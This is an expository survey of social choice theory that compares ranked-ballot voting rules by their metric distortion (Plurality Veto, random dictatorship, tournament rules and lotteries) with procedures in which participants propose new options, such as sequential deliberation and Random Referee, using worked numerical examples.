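# Voting on fixed options or proposing new ones: ranked ballots and sequential deliberation in group decisions

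## Choosing from a list and proposing something new

A group decision procedure turns the wishes of several people into one outcome for all of them. Social choice theory, the field of economics and philosophy that studies such procedures, mostly assumes that members vote on a fixed list of options, such as candidates for office or proposals drafted by an official. In committees, legislatures and residents' meetings, however, members often amend and merge proposals while deciding, and they may settle on something that nobody had in mind at the start.

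Fain, Goel and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice*, describe a university administrator who has millions of dollars to spend on her campus. When she asks students what they want most, they say a new gym, a new library or a new student centre. She could hold a vote on these three options, but it could not produce the plan that may suit the students best, which is a mixture such as new equipment for the existing gym, a remodelled dining hall and some money for scholarships. The administrator does not know of this mixture, and the students discover it only when they start talking to each other. Fain and colleagues propose to find such plans by having pairs of people bargain in succession, with each pair starting from the previous pair's outcome.

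### Three voters and three projects

We can count the loss in a smaller example. Suppose there are three projects, enough money for all of them, and three voters who each want two. A plan is written as a row of three digits, with 1 for a project that goes ahead and 0 for one that does not. The first voter wants 110, the second 101 and the third 011. Each voter's dissatisfaction with a plan is the number of projects on which it differs from what that voter wants.

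| Plan | Voter who wants 110 | Voter who wants 101 | Voter who wants 011 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 101 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 011 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Funding everything is the best plan for the three together, and nobody named it.

This table illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. An *alternative*, or option, is any possible outcome of the decision, whether or not anyone has listed it. Here there are eight, from 000 to 111. A person's *ideal point*, which many papers call a "bliss point", is the alternative they would choose if deciding alone. The *social cost* of an alternative is the sum of the distances from everyone's ideal points to that alternative. Here it is 4 for each voter's ideal point and 3 for 111.

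The gap widens as the group grows. Suppose there are ten projects and ten voters, and each voter objects to a different project and wants the other nine. Any voter's ideal point differs from each of the other nine voters' on two projects, so adopting it produces 18 disagreements in total. Funding all ten projects produces one disagreement per voter, for a total of 10. With a hundred voters and a hundred projects, the totals are 198 and 100. The ratio approaches 2, and Fain and colleagues use a case with this structure to prove that no rule that always picks some voter's ideal point can guarantee a ratio below 2. This limit applies to *random dictatorship*, the common baseline in which the group draws one voter by lot and adopts their ideal point, and also to far more careful rules that select some voter's ideal point.

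### What a ranking leaves out

An *ordinal ballot* records the order in which a person prefers the listed alternatives, but not how strongly. Someone who finds A slightly better than B ranks them in the same order as someone who prefers A because they find B unacceptable. *Strength of preference*, which economists also call cardinal information, is how much better one alternative is than another for a person. Some ballots record it, for instance by having voters grade the alternatives.

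Rankings are still enough to work out the result of every two-way contest. An alternative that beats each of the others by majority vote is a *Condorcet winner*, named after the eighteenth-century theorist who argued for electing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates. Three voters rank them A, B, C, D; five rank them A, C, B, D; seven rank them B, D, C, A; and six rank them C, B, D, A. Only six voters put C first, fewer than put A or B first, but C beats A by 13 votes to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. Other sets of rankings have no Condorcet winner because the majorities form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

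In the three-project case, a ballot listing only 110, 101 and 011 ends in a three-way tie, and whichever plan wins the tie-break, its total distance from the voters' favourite plans is 4. If somebody adds 111, each voter ranks it second, and it beats each of the other three by two votes to one. Ordinal voting could therefore have selected the best plan if it had been on the ballot, although a count of first preferences would still have missed it. An organiser can list all eight plans in this case, but twenty yes-or-no projects make more than a million, and in the campus example the organiser does not even know what the projects are.

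### Distance and distortion

Counting the projects on which a plan differs from a voter's wishes is one way to measure the distance between them. The general assumption is that people and alternatives lie in a common space and that each person prefers whatever is closer. Fujii, Oh and Sakaue (2026), in *Stay or Switch?*, set out the conditions these distances must meet. Every point is at distance zero from itself, the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x, and going from x to y directly is never longer than going through a third point z. The last condition, the triangle inequality, is the most important because it means that if two people have similar views, a plan close to one can't be very far from the other.

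The organiser does not see these distances. She sees rankings, and many different sets of distances would produce the same rankings. *Distortion* measures how badly that can hurt. For a chosen alternative x it is the largest value, over all distances that fit the ballots, of

social cost of x ÷ lowest social cost available.

The distortion of a voting rule is the highest value of this ratio over all possible elections. For a rule that uses chance, the numerator is the expected social cost. A distortion of 1 is perfect. Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced the measure in 2006, and Anshelevich and colleagues later combined it with the assumption about distances. With two options on the ballot, the majority's choice can have up to three times the social cost of the other option but no more, because anyone who prefers A to B must be at least half as far from B as A is.

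A social cost adds one person's distance to another's, which assumes a common unit, and that assumption is contested. Kenneth Arrow, whose work in the 1950s founded modern social choice theory, treated statements that one person's preference is stronger than another's as meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* finds his position plausible for voting, where it is often impossible to get more than a ranking from people, and less plausible for a planner assessing welfare. The project count has another weakness. It gives every project equal weight and judges each one separately, so it cannot represent a student who wants the dining hall remodelled only if the gym plan falls through.

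### When there is a middle

Some decisions have a natural compromise. Preferences over options on a line are *single-peaked* if, on each side of their ideal point, each person likes options less the further away they are. With tax rates, the usual example, a person whose ideal is 30 per cent prefers 25 to 20, and 35 to 40. Single-peakedness doesn't determine how that person compares 20 with 35, because those rates lie on opposite sides of the ideal. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, majority preferences cannot form a cycle, and the median voter's ideal point is a Condorcet winner. If dissatisfaction equals distance along the line, that point also has the lowest social cost.

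A *median graph* extends the idea of a middle to decisions with more than one dimension. It is a network of alternatives in which any three have exactly one median, meaning an alternative that lies on a shortest path between each pair of them.

- On a line, the median of three points is the one between the other two.
- On a tree, a network without loops, it is the place where the routes between the three meet.
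- On a grid of streets, one takes the middle of the three columns and the middle of the three rows. Corners (1, 5), (4, 2) and (6, 3) have their median at (4, 3), where none of the three stands.
- On lists of yes-or-no projects, one takes the majority on each project. The median of 110, 101 and 011 is 111.

Fain and colleagues prove their strongest guarantees for median graphs, but budget decisions often do not produce such graphs. If there is money for only two of the three projects, 111 drops out, and the three voters' favourites no longer have a median. The shortest route from 110 to 101 now runs through 100, the one from 101 to 011 through 001, and the one from 110 to 011 through 010. These three routes have no point in common. The same problem arises when people divide a fixed sum between items and each wants all of it for a different one, a case that Fain and colleagues treat separately.

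They also write that a median graph always has a Condorcet winner. With distance-based preferences, this holds for lines and trees if the number of voters is odd, but it can fail for project lists. Suppose five voters have ideal points 100, 010, 001, 111 and 111. Each project has three supporters, so the majority on each project gives 111, which has the lowest social cost, 6. But the three voters who want only one project each are closer to 000 than to 111, so funding nothing beats funding everything by three votes to two. The plan 100 then beats 000 by three to two, and 111 beats 100 by two to one with two voters indifferent, which completes a cycle. On such lists, the plan with the lowest social cost can lose a head-to-head vote even when it is on the ballot.

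### Two gains that are easy to confuse

A group that talks before deciding may learn how strongly its members care about the listed options, or it may find an option that was not listed. A procedure can deliver either improvement without the other.

Suppose five members of a residents' association must set an annual fee, and the ballot lists two proposals, no fee and $100. Three members would ideally pay $40 and two would ideally pay $100. Since $40 is closer to zero than to $100, "no fee" wins by three votes to two. Its social cost, the total difference in dollars between the fee and what each member wanted, is 3 × 40 + 2 × 100 = 320. The social cost of the $100 fee is only 3 × 60 = 180. The association could not have learned this from the ballots, because the three members would have voted the same way if they had wanted to pay nothing. In that case, "no fee" would have been the better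 proposal, with a social cost of 200 against 300.

If the members find out how strongly each of them feels, they can switch to the $100 fee and reduce the cost from 320 to 180. If somebody instead proposes $40, they can reduce it to 120 without measuring strength of preference, because $40 wins an ordinary vote against "no fee" by five to none and against $100 by three to two. In the three-project case, only a new proposal helps. Even if the administrator knew every distance in the table, she could do no better than 4 by choosing among the three plans that people named.

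Studies of voting usually calculate distortion by comparing the winner with the best alternative on the ballot, which for "no fee" gives 320 ÷ 180, or about 1.8. Fain and colleagues compare the winner with the best alternative in the whole space, which gives 320 ÷ 120, or about 2.7. A rule can score a perfect 1 on the first comparison and still leave the group with a poor outcome if every alternative on the ballot is poor.

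Researchers use the word "deliberation" for work on both gains. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (Goel, Goyal and Munagala, 2025) studies the first. In one of its models, groups of three compare two listed alternatives and report the one with the smaller total distance for the group. Combining many such reports brings the distortion down to at most 2.78, whereas no deterministic rule based on individual rankings can guarantee less than 3. The list of alternatives stays fixed throughout, as it does in *Deliberation via Matching* (2025), where voters talk in pairs. The campus example is about the second gain, although two people who bargain over a plan will also learn how much each part of it matters to the other.

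Asking small groups for their favourite plan secures neither gain. Goel and colleagues give an example in which every voter is at a distance of just over 1 from one common plan. Each possible group of a given size also has a tailored plan, at distance 1 from the group's members and 3 from everyone else. Every group names its tailored plan because it suits the members slightly better, so no group proposes the common plan. Whichever named plan wins, the average voter's distance from it in a large population is nearly 3, when it could have been just over 1. The members of each group know how strongly they feel, but nothing in the procedure makes them consider anyone outside the group.

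Ranked ballots and proposal-making both risk manipulation and path dependence. A person manipulates a procedure when they misreport their preferences and get an outcome they truly prefer to the one an honest report would have produced. A procedure is path-dependent when the same preferences can lead to different final outcomes, depending on the starting point or the order of the steps. The damage from path dependence can build up. Fujii and colleagues prove that if options arrive one at a time and each faces the current winner in a majority vote, the cost of the winner after ten options can be almost 19 times that of the best of the ten.

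## Collecting ranked ballots: what they reveal and what they lose

In *The Power of Two*, Ye (2026) imagines a hiring committee of 99 people choosing between two candidates, X and Y. Fifty members slightly prefer X, while the other 49 strongly prefer Y, perhaps because Y fits their vision for the department and they expect X to seriously harm it. X wins the majority vote by 50 to 49, although Y would be better for the committee as a whole.

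Suppose X and Y are one unit apart, the 50 members are 0.49 from X and 0.51 from Y, and the 49 are exactly at Y. The total distance from all members to X is then 50 × 0.49 + 49 × 1 = 73.5, and the total distance to Y is 50 × 0.51 = 25.5. As with the residents' fee, the organiser cannot tell this from the ballots. The ballots would be the same if the 50 members agreed with X completely and the 49 only just leaned towards Y, but the total distance would then be about 25 for X and 74 for Y.

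She can still infer a bound from the size of the majority. If a share s of the voters prefer X to Y, then the voters' total distance from X is at most 2/s − 1 times their total distance from Y. Let D be the distance between the two options and n the number of voters. As with a bare majority, each supporter of X is at least D/2 from Y, so the total distance from Y is at least s × n × D/2. Replacing Y with X doesn't increase the distance for any of X's supporters, and it increases the distance for each of the other voters by at most D, so the total rises by at most (1 − s) × n × D. This increase is at most 2(1 − s)/s times the total distance from Y, and adding 1 gives the bound.

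A 90 per cent majority therefore limits the possible loss to a ratio of about 1.2, and a two-thirds majority limits it to 2. If X gets 50 of the 99 votes, the limit is 2.96 for electing X and 3.04 for electing Y. An organiser who wants to limit the worst case should follow the majority and elect X, even though X is the wrong choice in the committee that Ye describes.

### Why no rule can guarantee less than 3

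Ye uses an exact tie to show a problem for every voting rule. Candidate X is at 0 on a line and Y is at 1. Half of the n voters are just to X's side of the midpoint, and the other half are at 1. If X wins, the first half are each about 1/2 from the winner and the second half are each 1 away, for a total distance of about 3n/4. If Y wins, the total is about n/4.

Electing Y instead avoids this loss but can cause an equal one. If X's supporters are at 0 and Y's supporters are just beyond the middle, the ballots are the same as before, but the voters' total distance is now 3n/4 from Y and n/4 from X. A *deterministic* rule always elects the same option when it receives the same ballots, so in one of the two cases it must choose the option with three times the total distance of the other. No other way of counting the ballots can prevent this, because a ballot with two options shows only which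 one the voter prefers.

Tossing a coin does better on average, with an expected cost of n/2 in both cases, twice the lowest available. A lottery that favours either option does worse in one of the cases, so no rule can guarantee an expected cost below twice the lowest.

### Reaching 3 with a veto

When Anshelevich and colleagues proved this lower bound in 2015, they conjectured that some deterministic rule could match it. They could prove only an upper bound of 5, for Copeland's rule, which elects the option that wins the most two-way contests. Munagala and Wang lowered the upper bound to about 4.236 in 2019 and defined a group of options called the *matching uncovered set*. An option a belongs to this set if, for every other option b, each voter i can be paired with a voter j (possibly i), using each j only once, so that i ranks a at least as high as some option c that j ranks at least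 as high as b. The total distance from the voters to any option in the set is at most three times the total for the best option, but Munagala and Wang could not prove that the set always has a member. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020), in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, proved that it does, which confirmed that a deterministic rule can match the lower bound.

Their own rule requires a search for the right pairing of voters. Kizilkaya and Kempe replaced it with a procedure that people can run by hand, in *Plurality Veto* (2022):

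1. Each option starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first.
2. The voters take turns. Each removes one point from the option they like least among those that still have points.
3. The option that loses its last point last is the winner.

In the 21-voter election where C was the Condorcet winner, for example, D has no first choices, so it never gets any points.

| Voters, in order | Ranking | Points they remove | A | B | C |
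|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | 3 from C | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | A, C, B, D | 5 from B | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | B, D, C, A | 7 from A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | C, B, D, A | 1 from A, 2 from B, then 3 from C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C wins. A has the most first choices, but 13 voters rank it last and it has only 8 points, so it loses regardless of the order of the turns.

The proof that the winner w costs at most three times as much as the best option o takes a few lines, and Chen, Cheng and Wang (2026), in *Tree Plurality Veto*, give a compact version. Suppose voter v removes a point that came from voter u, whose first choice is t. The winner still had points at that moment, so v likes w at least as much as t. Writing d for distance, we get

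d(v, w) ≤ d(v, t) ≤ d(v, o) + d(o, u) + d(u, t) ≤ d(v, o) + 2d(u, o).

The middle step applies the triangle inequality along the route from v to o to u to t. The last step holds because u is at least as close to their first choice as to o. Every voter removes exactly one point and supplies exactly one, so each voter appears once as v and once as u when we sum these inequalities. The left sides add up to the cost of w, and the right sides to three times the cost of o.

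The result can depend on the order in which voters take their turns. If the four groups in the table go from the bottom row to the top, B wins instead of C. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2023), in *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion*, call this a fatal flaw for practical use, because swapping two people's ballots can change the result. They fix it by having all voters act at once. Each voter takes points from their lowest remaining option at the same steady rate until they have removed one point in total. An option drops out when it has no points left and some voter still ranks it lowest among the remaining options. In the 21-voter election, D drops out immediately, A about 62 per cent of the way through and B at about 97 per cent, so C wins.

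The repair also gives compromises a chance to win. Under the original rule, an option that everybody ranks second can never win, because it starts with no points. In the three-project example, this rules out 111, the plan with the lowest social cost, even if somebody adds it to the ballot. Under the simultaneous version, 111 ties with the other three plans if each of them is a different voter's last choice, but it can still lose if two voters share a last choice. Electing 110 instead would still meet the guarantee of 3, because its social cost is only 4/3 of the lowest.

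The guarantee also assumes that every voter ranks the options exactly by distance. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024) instead models rankings as partly random, and proves that the distortion of Plurality Veto then grows with the number of options.

### Letting chance choose the winner

Rules that use chance can achieve a distortion below 3. Random dictatorship guarantees 3 − 2/n with n voters, which is barely below 3 in a large electorate. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) presented the first rule to beat 3 by a fixed margin, with a distortion of 2.753. This remained the best result for more than three years. In 2026, two researchers independently lowered it to 2.5, Shah reached 2.1441 in *Draw, Then Draw*, and Cai, Frank and colleagues reached 2.1248 in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*. No rule based on rankings can go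 below 2.11264, so little further improvement is possible.

The rule that Cai and colleagues use comes from a game. In the simplest version, two players each name an option, and a randomly drawn voter decides which is better. A player who always names the same option may be easy to beat, so the best strategy is generally to choose at random, with a set probability for each option. The group can elect its winner by drawing once from these probabilities. This rule, called maximal lotteries, has a distortion of 3. If one player must instead name an option that beats two independent draws from the other player's probabilities, the resulting lottery has a distortion of 7/3. The record rule adjusts how strongly the game rewards a challenger that a voter prefers to most of the lottery.

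An organiser may have good reasons to avoid such a rule. In *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) point out that a lottery may give a chance to options that most voters find unacceptable, and that lotteries over many options are hard to explain and audit. They prove that a lottery between only two options can always achieve distortion below 3, though the improvement is far too small to matter in practice. The gain is larger when one option is popular. If half of the voters rank the same option first, the group can elect it with probability 2/3 and otherwise elect an option that a veto procedure selects from the remaining voters' first choices. This lowers the distortion to 7/3, and no method limited to two options can guarantee less in every election.

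These figures are also averages over the random draw. In the tied example with X at 0 and Y at 1, the coin flip selects X half the time, and the voters' total distance from the outcome is then three times the minimum.

### Counting only two-way contests

Many rules need less than the full ballots. A *tournament rule*, as the term is used here, uses only the results and margins of votes between two options at a time. These omit some of the information in the rankings. Suppose two voters submit the ballots A, B, C and C, B, A. Every two-way contest ends 1–1. The ballots B, A, C and C, A, B give the same results, so a tournament rule has to treat the two cases alike, even though both voters rank B second in the first case and A second in the other.

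Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond*, proved that this weakens the guarantee a rule can give. No deterministic tournament rule can guarantee a distortion below 3.1128, and they designed one that guarantees 3.9312. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, showed that the best possible guarantee lies between 3.1828 and 3.8284. For the lower figure, they used a computer to construct a table of contest results between 17 options. For each option, they found ballots and distances that fit the table and put that option at least 3.1828 times as far from the voters, in total, as the best one, so whichever option a rule elects could be that bad. With only five or six options, their rule guarantees about 3.33.

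With a little more information, a rule can close the gap or do better. A lottery based on two-way margins can guarantee 3, and one that also uses the results of votes among three options at a time can guarantee 7/3. *Deliberation via Matching* shows that adding discussion in pairs lets a deterministic tournament rule guarantee 3. Copeland's rule uses less information, only the winner of each contest and not the margin, and it guarantees no better than 5.

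### What voters have to do

Ranking ten options can take a voter more than twenty comparisons, and many elections collect shorter rankings. New York City lets voters rank up to five candidates, and San Francisco up to ten. Gkatzelis and colleagues assume complete rankings, as do their successors, but Sun and Zhu (2026), in *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting*, calculate what an organiser loses by using shorter ballots. With ten options, the best guarantees for a deterministic rule are as follows.

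| What each voter reports | Best possible distortion |
|---|---|
| First choice | 19 |
| First and second choice | 9 |
| Five highest choices | between 3 and 13 |
| All ten in order | 3 |

The figure of 19 comes from the bound 2/s − 1, where s is the share of voters who rank the winner first. If each option is the first choice of a tenth of the voters, s = 1/10. With m options, the first row is 2m − 1. For six or more options, the second row is m − 1, so adding a second choice to the ballot roughly halves the worst case.

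Plurality Veto asks each voter for only a first choice and a veto, and still guarantees 3. But voters have to cast their vetoes one after another, which is manageable in a committee but impractical in a city. Chen and colleagues offer a compromise. Suppose the voters name a hundred different favourites. The organiser sorts them into ten batches of ten. The supporters of each batch rank its ten options, Plurality Veto selects a winner from each batch, and then everybody ranks the ten winners for a final veto. Voters answer in three rounds and never rank more than ten options at a time, but the guarantee weakens from 3 to 5.

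Voters have the least to do when they compare just two options at a time. Anagnostides and Fotakis (2021), in *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information*, found that the distortion of a knockout bracket, which needs m − 1 contests for m options, grows only with the logarithm of m. Fujii and colleagues studied a procedure in which new options challenge the current winner one at a time. It uses the same number of contests but gives a much weaker guarantee. With fewer than m − 1 contests there is no guarantee, because no chain of comparisons connects some of the options to the rest.

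In a large electorate, the organiser can also spread the work by estimating each two-way margin from a random sample of voters. *Deliberation via Matching* shows that with m options and far more than m² log m voters, a voter will very probably have to compare only one pair. Because the margins are estimated, the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

### The case for asking only for an order

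Most people can say which of two options they prefer, but few could answer Ye's mock question of whether they prefer X at least √2 times as much as Y. AIhub's *#IJCAI2022 distinguished paper* (2022) adds that people might misstate their intensity to influence the result. People can misreport rankings too, but they can't gain extra weight by claiming to care more. Each of the 50 members who slightly prefer X has the same influence as each of the 49 who strongly prefer Y, and some people will regard this equality as the purpose of a vote, whatever its effect on the total cost.

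Two-way results are also easy to check. Ten options produce only 45 contests, compared with more than 3.6 million possible rankings, so an election office can publish the result of every contest for anyone to add up. Charikar and colleagues list this ease of checking among the attractions of tournament rules, along with how easily organisers can summarise the results.

*Improved Metric Distortion via Threshold Approvals* (2023) studies a middle course, in which voters mark every option whose distance from them is within a chosen multiple of the distance to their favourite. Voters need to compare only their own feelings about the options, not their feelings with other people's.

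### Comparing one person's intensity with another's

Distortion adds up distances across people, so anyone who agrees with Arrow that such sums are meaningless has no reason to prefer a rule with a distortion of 3 to one with a distortion of 5.

The assumption is also stronger than it looks. If X and Y are at distance D, the triangle inequality requires each voter's distances to X and Y to differ by at most D and to add up to at least D. This puts everyone on the same scale, since nobody can prefer one option to the other by more than D or be within less than D/2 of both. Sun and Zhu give an example without these limits, in which voter A has a cost of 0 for the first option and 0.01 for the second, while voter B has costs of 1 and 0. The ballots are tied, so a rule may elect the first option, whose total cost is 1, over the second, whose total cost is 0.01. The ratio is 100, and replacing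 0.01 with a smaller number can make it as large as one likes. The bound of 3 therefore depends on the assumption that A cannot care so much less than B about the choice.

Cai and colleagues reply that a low-distortion rule is not given the distances and has to do well for all distances that fit the ballots. They treat the guarantee more as a sign that a rule does not behave unreasonably than as a claim that a particular space describes the voters. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can measure the distances, but it does not answer Arrow's complaint, because a guarantee that covers every possible set of comparable intensities still assumes that intensities can be compared.

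Voters' preferences can also be compared without a common space. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2026) uses the older convention that each voter has a total value of 1 to divide among the options. Under this convention, even the best lottery has a worst-case loss that grows with the square root of the number of options, and for deterministic rules the loss grows with the square of that number. An organiser who cannot decide between the two conventions could use the rule in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023). It first discards options with few first choices, including any compromise that few people rank first, and then runs Plurality Veto on the rest. Its distortion is only slightly above 9 under the common-space convention, and its loss under the other convention grows no faster than for the best deterministic rules.

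Someone who rejects all comparisons of intensity can still judge rules by properties that refer only to rankings. Kizilkaya and Kempe prove that under the simultaneous veto, an option that a majority ranks first always wins, an option that a majority ranks last never wins, and moving the winner up on a ballot cannot make it lose. The first property means that Ye's committee must elect X, and someone who thinks intensities cannot be compared has no grounds for calling that a mistake.

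## Taking proposals from participants and putting them to a vote

The simplest way to open a ballot to new options is to let members submit them before the group votes. A fixed list narrows what people say they want. *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) describes a study that asked people what they value in a job. Almost everyone chose one of five answers when these were listed, but nearly 60 per cent named something else when people answered in their own words.

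Open submissions work well if the best option is somebody's favourite. On a line it always is, because the best option is the median voter's ideal point. In the residents' association, open submissions would have put the $40 fee on the ballot. In any other space, the best option is also somebody's favourite if more than half of the members share an ideal point. Moving the outcome away from that point takes it farther from each of them by the full distance of the move, and brings it closer to anyone else by at most that distance.

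### A compromise that nobody submits

Suppose 100 committee members agree on a text, except that each wants to add one clause of their own and objects to everyone else's. If they all submit their favourite version, none of the 100 proposals is the plain text. If the distance between two versions is the number of clauses on which they differ, the total distance to the members' favourites is 198 for any submitted version and 100 for the plain text, the same totals as for the hundred voters who each objected to a different project.

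The options form a star, with the plain text at the centre and the members' versions at the tips. Fain and colleagues used this structure to prove the lower bound of 2. A better method of counting the votes can't help this committee, because every version on the ballot has the same cost, 198.

A group that picks the best of its members' ideal points can't do worse than this. The distance between two members' ideal points is at most the sum of their distances from the best option. Adding this up over all pairs in a group of n shows that the members' total distance from an ideal point is, on average, at most 2 − 2/n times their total distance from the best option. The best ideal point does at least as well as the average one, so the same limit applies to it. For 100 members the limit is 1.98, exactly the ratio in the star.

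The group still has to pick a good proposal from the list, and rankings can lead it to a worse one. Plurality Veto, in which voters take turns removing a point from the remaining option they like least, keeps the loss within almost the same limit. Suppose voter v removes a point that voter u gave to u's own proposal. Then v likes the winner at least as much as that proposal. If the proposal is u's ideal point, v's distance from the winner is at most v's distance from the best option plus u's distance from it. Every voter gives one point and removes one, so adding up these distances shows that the winner's total distance from the voters is at most twice that of the best option, even if nobody submitted the best option. A committee that collects everyone's true ideal and then uses this rule therefore gets a guarantee of 2 against every possible outcome, whereas the usual guarantee of 3 covers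 only the outcomes on the ballot.

### Asking for longer lists

An organiser might try to find the compromise by asking each voter for several favourites. In the star, two favourites would be enough, because every member likes the plain text better than anyone else's version. But a longer list can fill up with variations on the voter's own idea. If each member has thought of ten wordings for their clause and prefers all ten to a text without it, the members' top-ten lists will contain 1,000 versions, each on only one list, and none of the lists will include the plain text.

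Gross, Anshelevich and Xia (2017), in *Vote Until Two of You Agree*, calculated how little such lists can reveal. Suppose there are m options, every voter's ideal point is one of them, and each voter reports their k favourites, where k is less than half of m. No rule that uses only these lists can guarantee a distortion below

2 − 2/⌊m/k⌋,

where ⌊m/k⌋ is m/k rounded down. This holds even for rules that use chance. With a thousand options, the bound is 1.998 if voters name one favourite and 1.98 if they name ten. It is still 1.5 if they name 250.

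To prove this, Gross and colleagues sort the options into clusters of k and divide the voters equally among the clusters. Each voter lists the options in their own cluster. One cluster is in the middle, one step from each of the others, which are two steps from each other. Some voters list the best option, but the lists look alike for every cluster, so the organiser can't tell which cluster is in the middle. The organiser will probably choose an option from an outer cluster, whose total distance from the voters is nearly twice that of the best option. Fain and colleagues conclude that on median graphs longer lists do not improve on the bound of 2 unless k is a sizeable share of all the options. With a million options, a voter would have to name 50,000 to bring the bound down to 1.9.

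If voters' ideal points need not be among the options, the bound rises to 3 − 2/⌊m/k⌋. Short lists can still work for a group that has few options. Gross and colleagues describe a rule that asks randomly drawn voters for their favourite until two of them name the same option, which then wins. With three options, the rule's distortion is at most 2.335, and no rule that uses only first choices can guarantee less than 2.333. The rule would suit friends choosing between three restaurants. In the committee with 100 different versions, the drawing would end only when the same member was drawn twice.

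### When somebody does submit the compromise

If one member submits the plain text, a vote can select it, because it beats each of the other versions by 99 votes to 1. Plan 111 likewise beat the other three plans once somebody had added it to the ballot. The loss in the star therefore comes from the missing option, not from the use of rankings. Someone other than a voter could write the missing option, such as a facilitator, or a language model could do it.

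Beyond the star, *Condorcet winners on median spaces* (Buechel, 2013) proves that with single-peaked preferences on a median graph and an odd number of voters, only the option with the lowest social cost can be a Condorcet winner. So if an organiser could list every option on such a graph, and one beat all the others, it would be the best one. Trees, including the star, always have such a winner. If people rank options strictly by distance, any median graph without a three-dimensional cube, such as a grid of streets, also has one. Three yes-or-no projects form a cube, which is why funding nothing could beat the best plan in the earlier example with five voters.

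Even with only two projects, majority votes can form a cycle if people do not rank strictly by distance. In an example with the same structure as one of Buechel's, one voter wants neither a gym nor a library, another wants only the gym, and a third wants only the library. Building neither has the lowest social cost, 2. The second and third voters are equally far from "neither" and "both", and if each slightly prefers "both", it beats "neither" by two votes to one. "Gym only" then beats "both", and "neither" beats "gym only", which completes the cycle.

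The organiser can avoid this cycle by holding a separate vote on each project. Each building then loses by two votes to one, and the group ends up with the best plan. The same method works for longer lists of independent projects, because the majority on each project gives the plan with the lowest social cost. More generally, on any median graph the best option beats every option one step away from it. *Generalizing the Single-Crossing Property on Lines and Trees to Intermediate Preferences* (2015) calls such an option a "local" Condorcet winner. But the organiser must know the projects before the voting starts, and the campus administrator did not know them.

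Outside median graphs, rankings can also leave it unclear whether a compromise is any good. In *Random Dictators with a Random Referee*, Fain, Goel and colleagues (2020) give an example with three voters who each rank their own proposal first, a common compromise second and the other two proposals last. If the proposals are two steps apart and each is one step from the compromise, the compromise's total distance from the voters is 3 and each proposal's is 4. The ballots would be the same if the proposals were still one step from the compromise but only just over one step apart, and then each proposal's total would be just over 2. Because the rankings don't show which case applies, no lottery based on them can guarantee a distortion below 1.2.

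In a large group, this uncertainty almost disappears. Suppose each of 100 voters proposes their ideal point and ranks the compromise second. Replacing any one proposal with the compromise leaves the other 99 voters no worse off, since they all prefer the compromise to that proposal. Only the proposal's author loses, and because the author prefers the compromise to everyone else's proposal, their loss is no greater than the distance from their proposal to any other voter's ideal point. The compromise's total distance from the voters' ideal points is therefore at most 100/99 that of any proposal, whatever the individual distances are. An organiser who sees one option in second place on every ballot can adopt it with little risk.

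### Letting a random sample propose

A committee can ask all its members for proposals, but a city has too many residents for anyone to read a proposal from each. The organiser can instead draw a few residents at random and ask only them. Under random dictatorship, the organiser asks just one, but the guarantee of 3 holds only on average, so the result of a single draw can be worse.

Suppose 99 voters have their ideal point at A and one has it at B, one unit away. The total distance from the voters to the chosen option is 1 for A and 99 for B. Random dictatorship, which adopts the favourite of one randomly drawn voter, chooses B 1% of the time, so the expected total distance is 1.98. Fain, Goel and colleagues propose *Random Referee*, which draws three voters. The first two each name their favourite option, and the third chooses between them. B wins only if at least two of the three draws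 pick the one voter who wants it, which happens about three times in 10,000. The expected total distance falls to about 1.03.

The method works because only two of the three people need to be close to the best option. If both proposers are close to it, their favourites are too, so either choice by the referee is good. If one proposer and the referee are close to it, the other proposer may name something terrible, but the referee will choose it only if it is at least as close to the referee as the good proposal is.

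To measure the risk, Fain and colleagues use *squared distortion*, the worst-case expected value of the square of the cost ratio, which gives more weight to rare disasters. In the example with A and B, it is about 99 for random dictatorship and 3.9 for Random Referee. Random Referee's squared distortion never exceeds 21, while that of any rule that uses only short lists of favourites can grow in proportion to the number of options. Random Referee's ordinary distortion is proven to be at most the square root of 21, about 4.58, which is a weaker guarantee than random dictatorship's 3. But if options are points on a plane and every voter's ideal point is available, Random Referee's distortion is below 1.97, while the distortion of rules that use only short lists approaches 2 as the numbers of voters and options grow. Fain and colleagues proved the 1.97 limit with a computer search, and they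 suspect that the true value is below 1.75.

An organiser who can hold a general vote can ask more people for proposals. *Concentration of Distortion* (Fain, Fan and Munagala, 2020) analyses a procedure in which k randomly drawn voters each submit their favourite option and then everybody votes on the submissions. The winner is the option that wins the most two-way contests. In a large electorate, the probability that the winner's total distance from voters' views is more than c times that of the best option is at most (11/c)^k, for any c above 11. For example, the chance that it is more than 22 times the minimum is at most 1 in 32 with five proposers and 1 in 1,024 with ten. The number 11 comes from the method of proof and may be far too pessimistic. Each extra proposer lowers the upper limit on the risk by the same factor, and the number of proposers needed does not depend on the size of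 the city.

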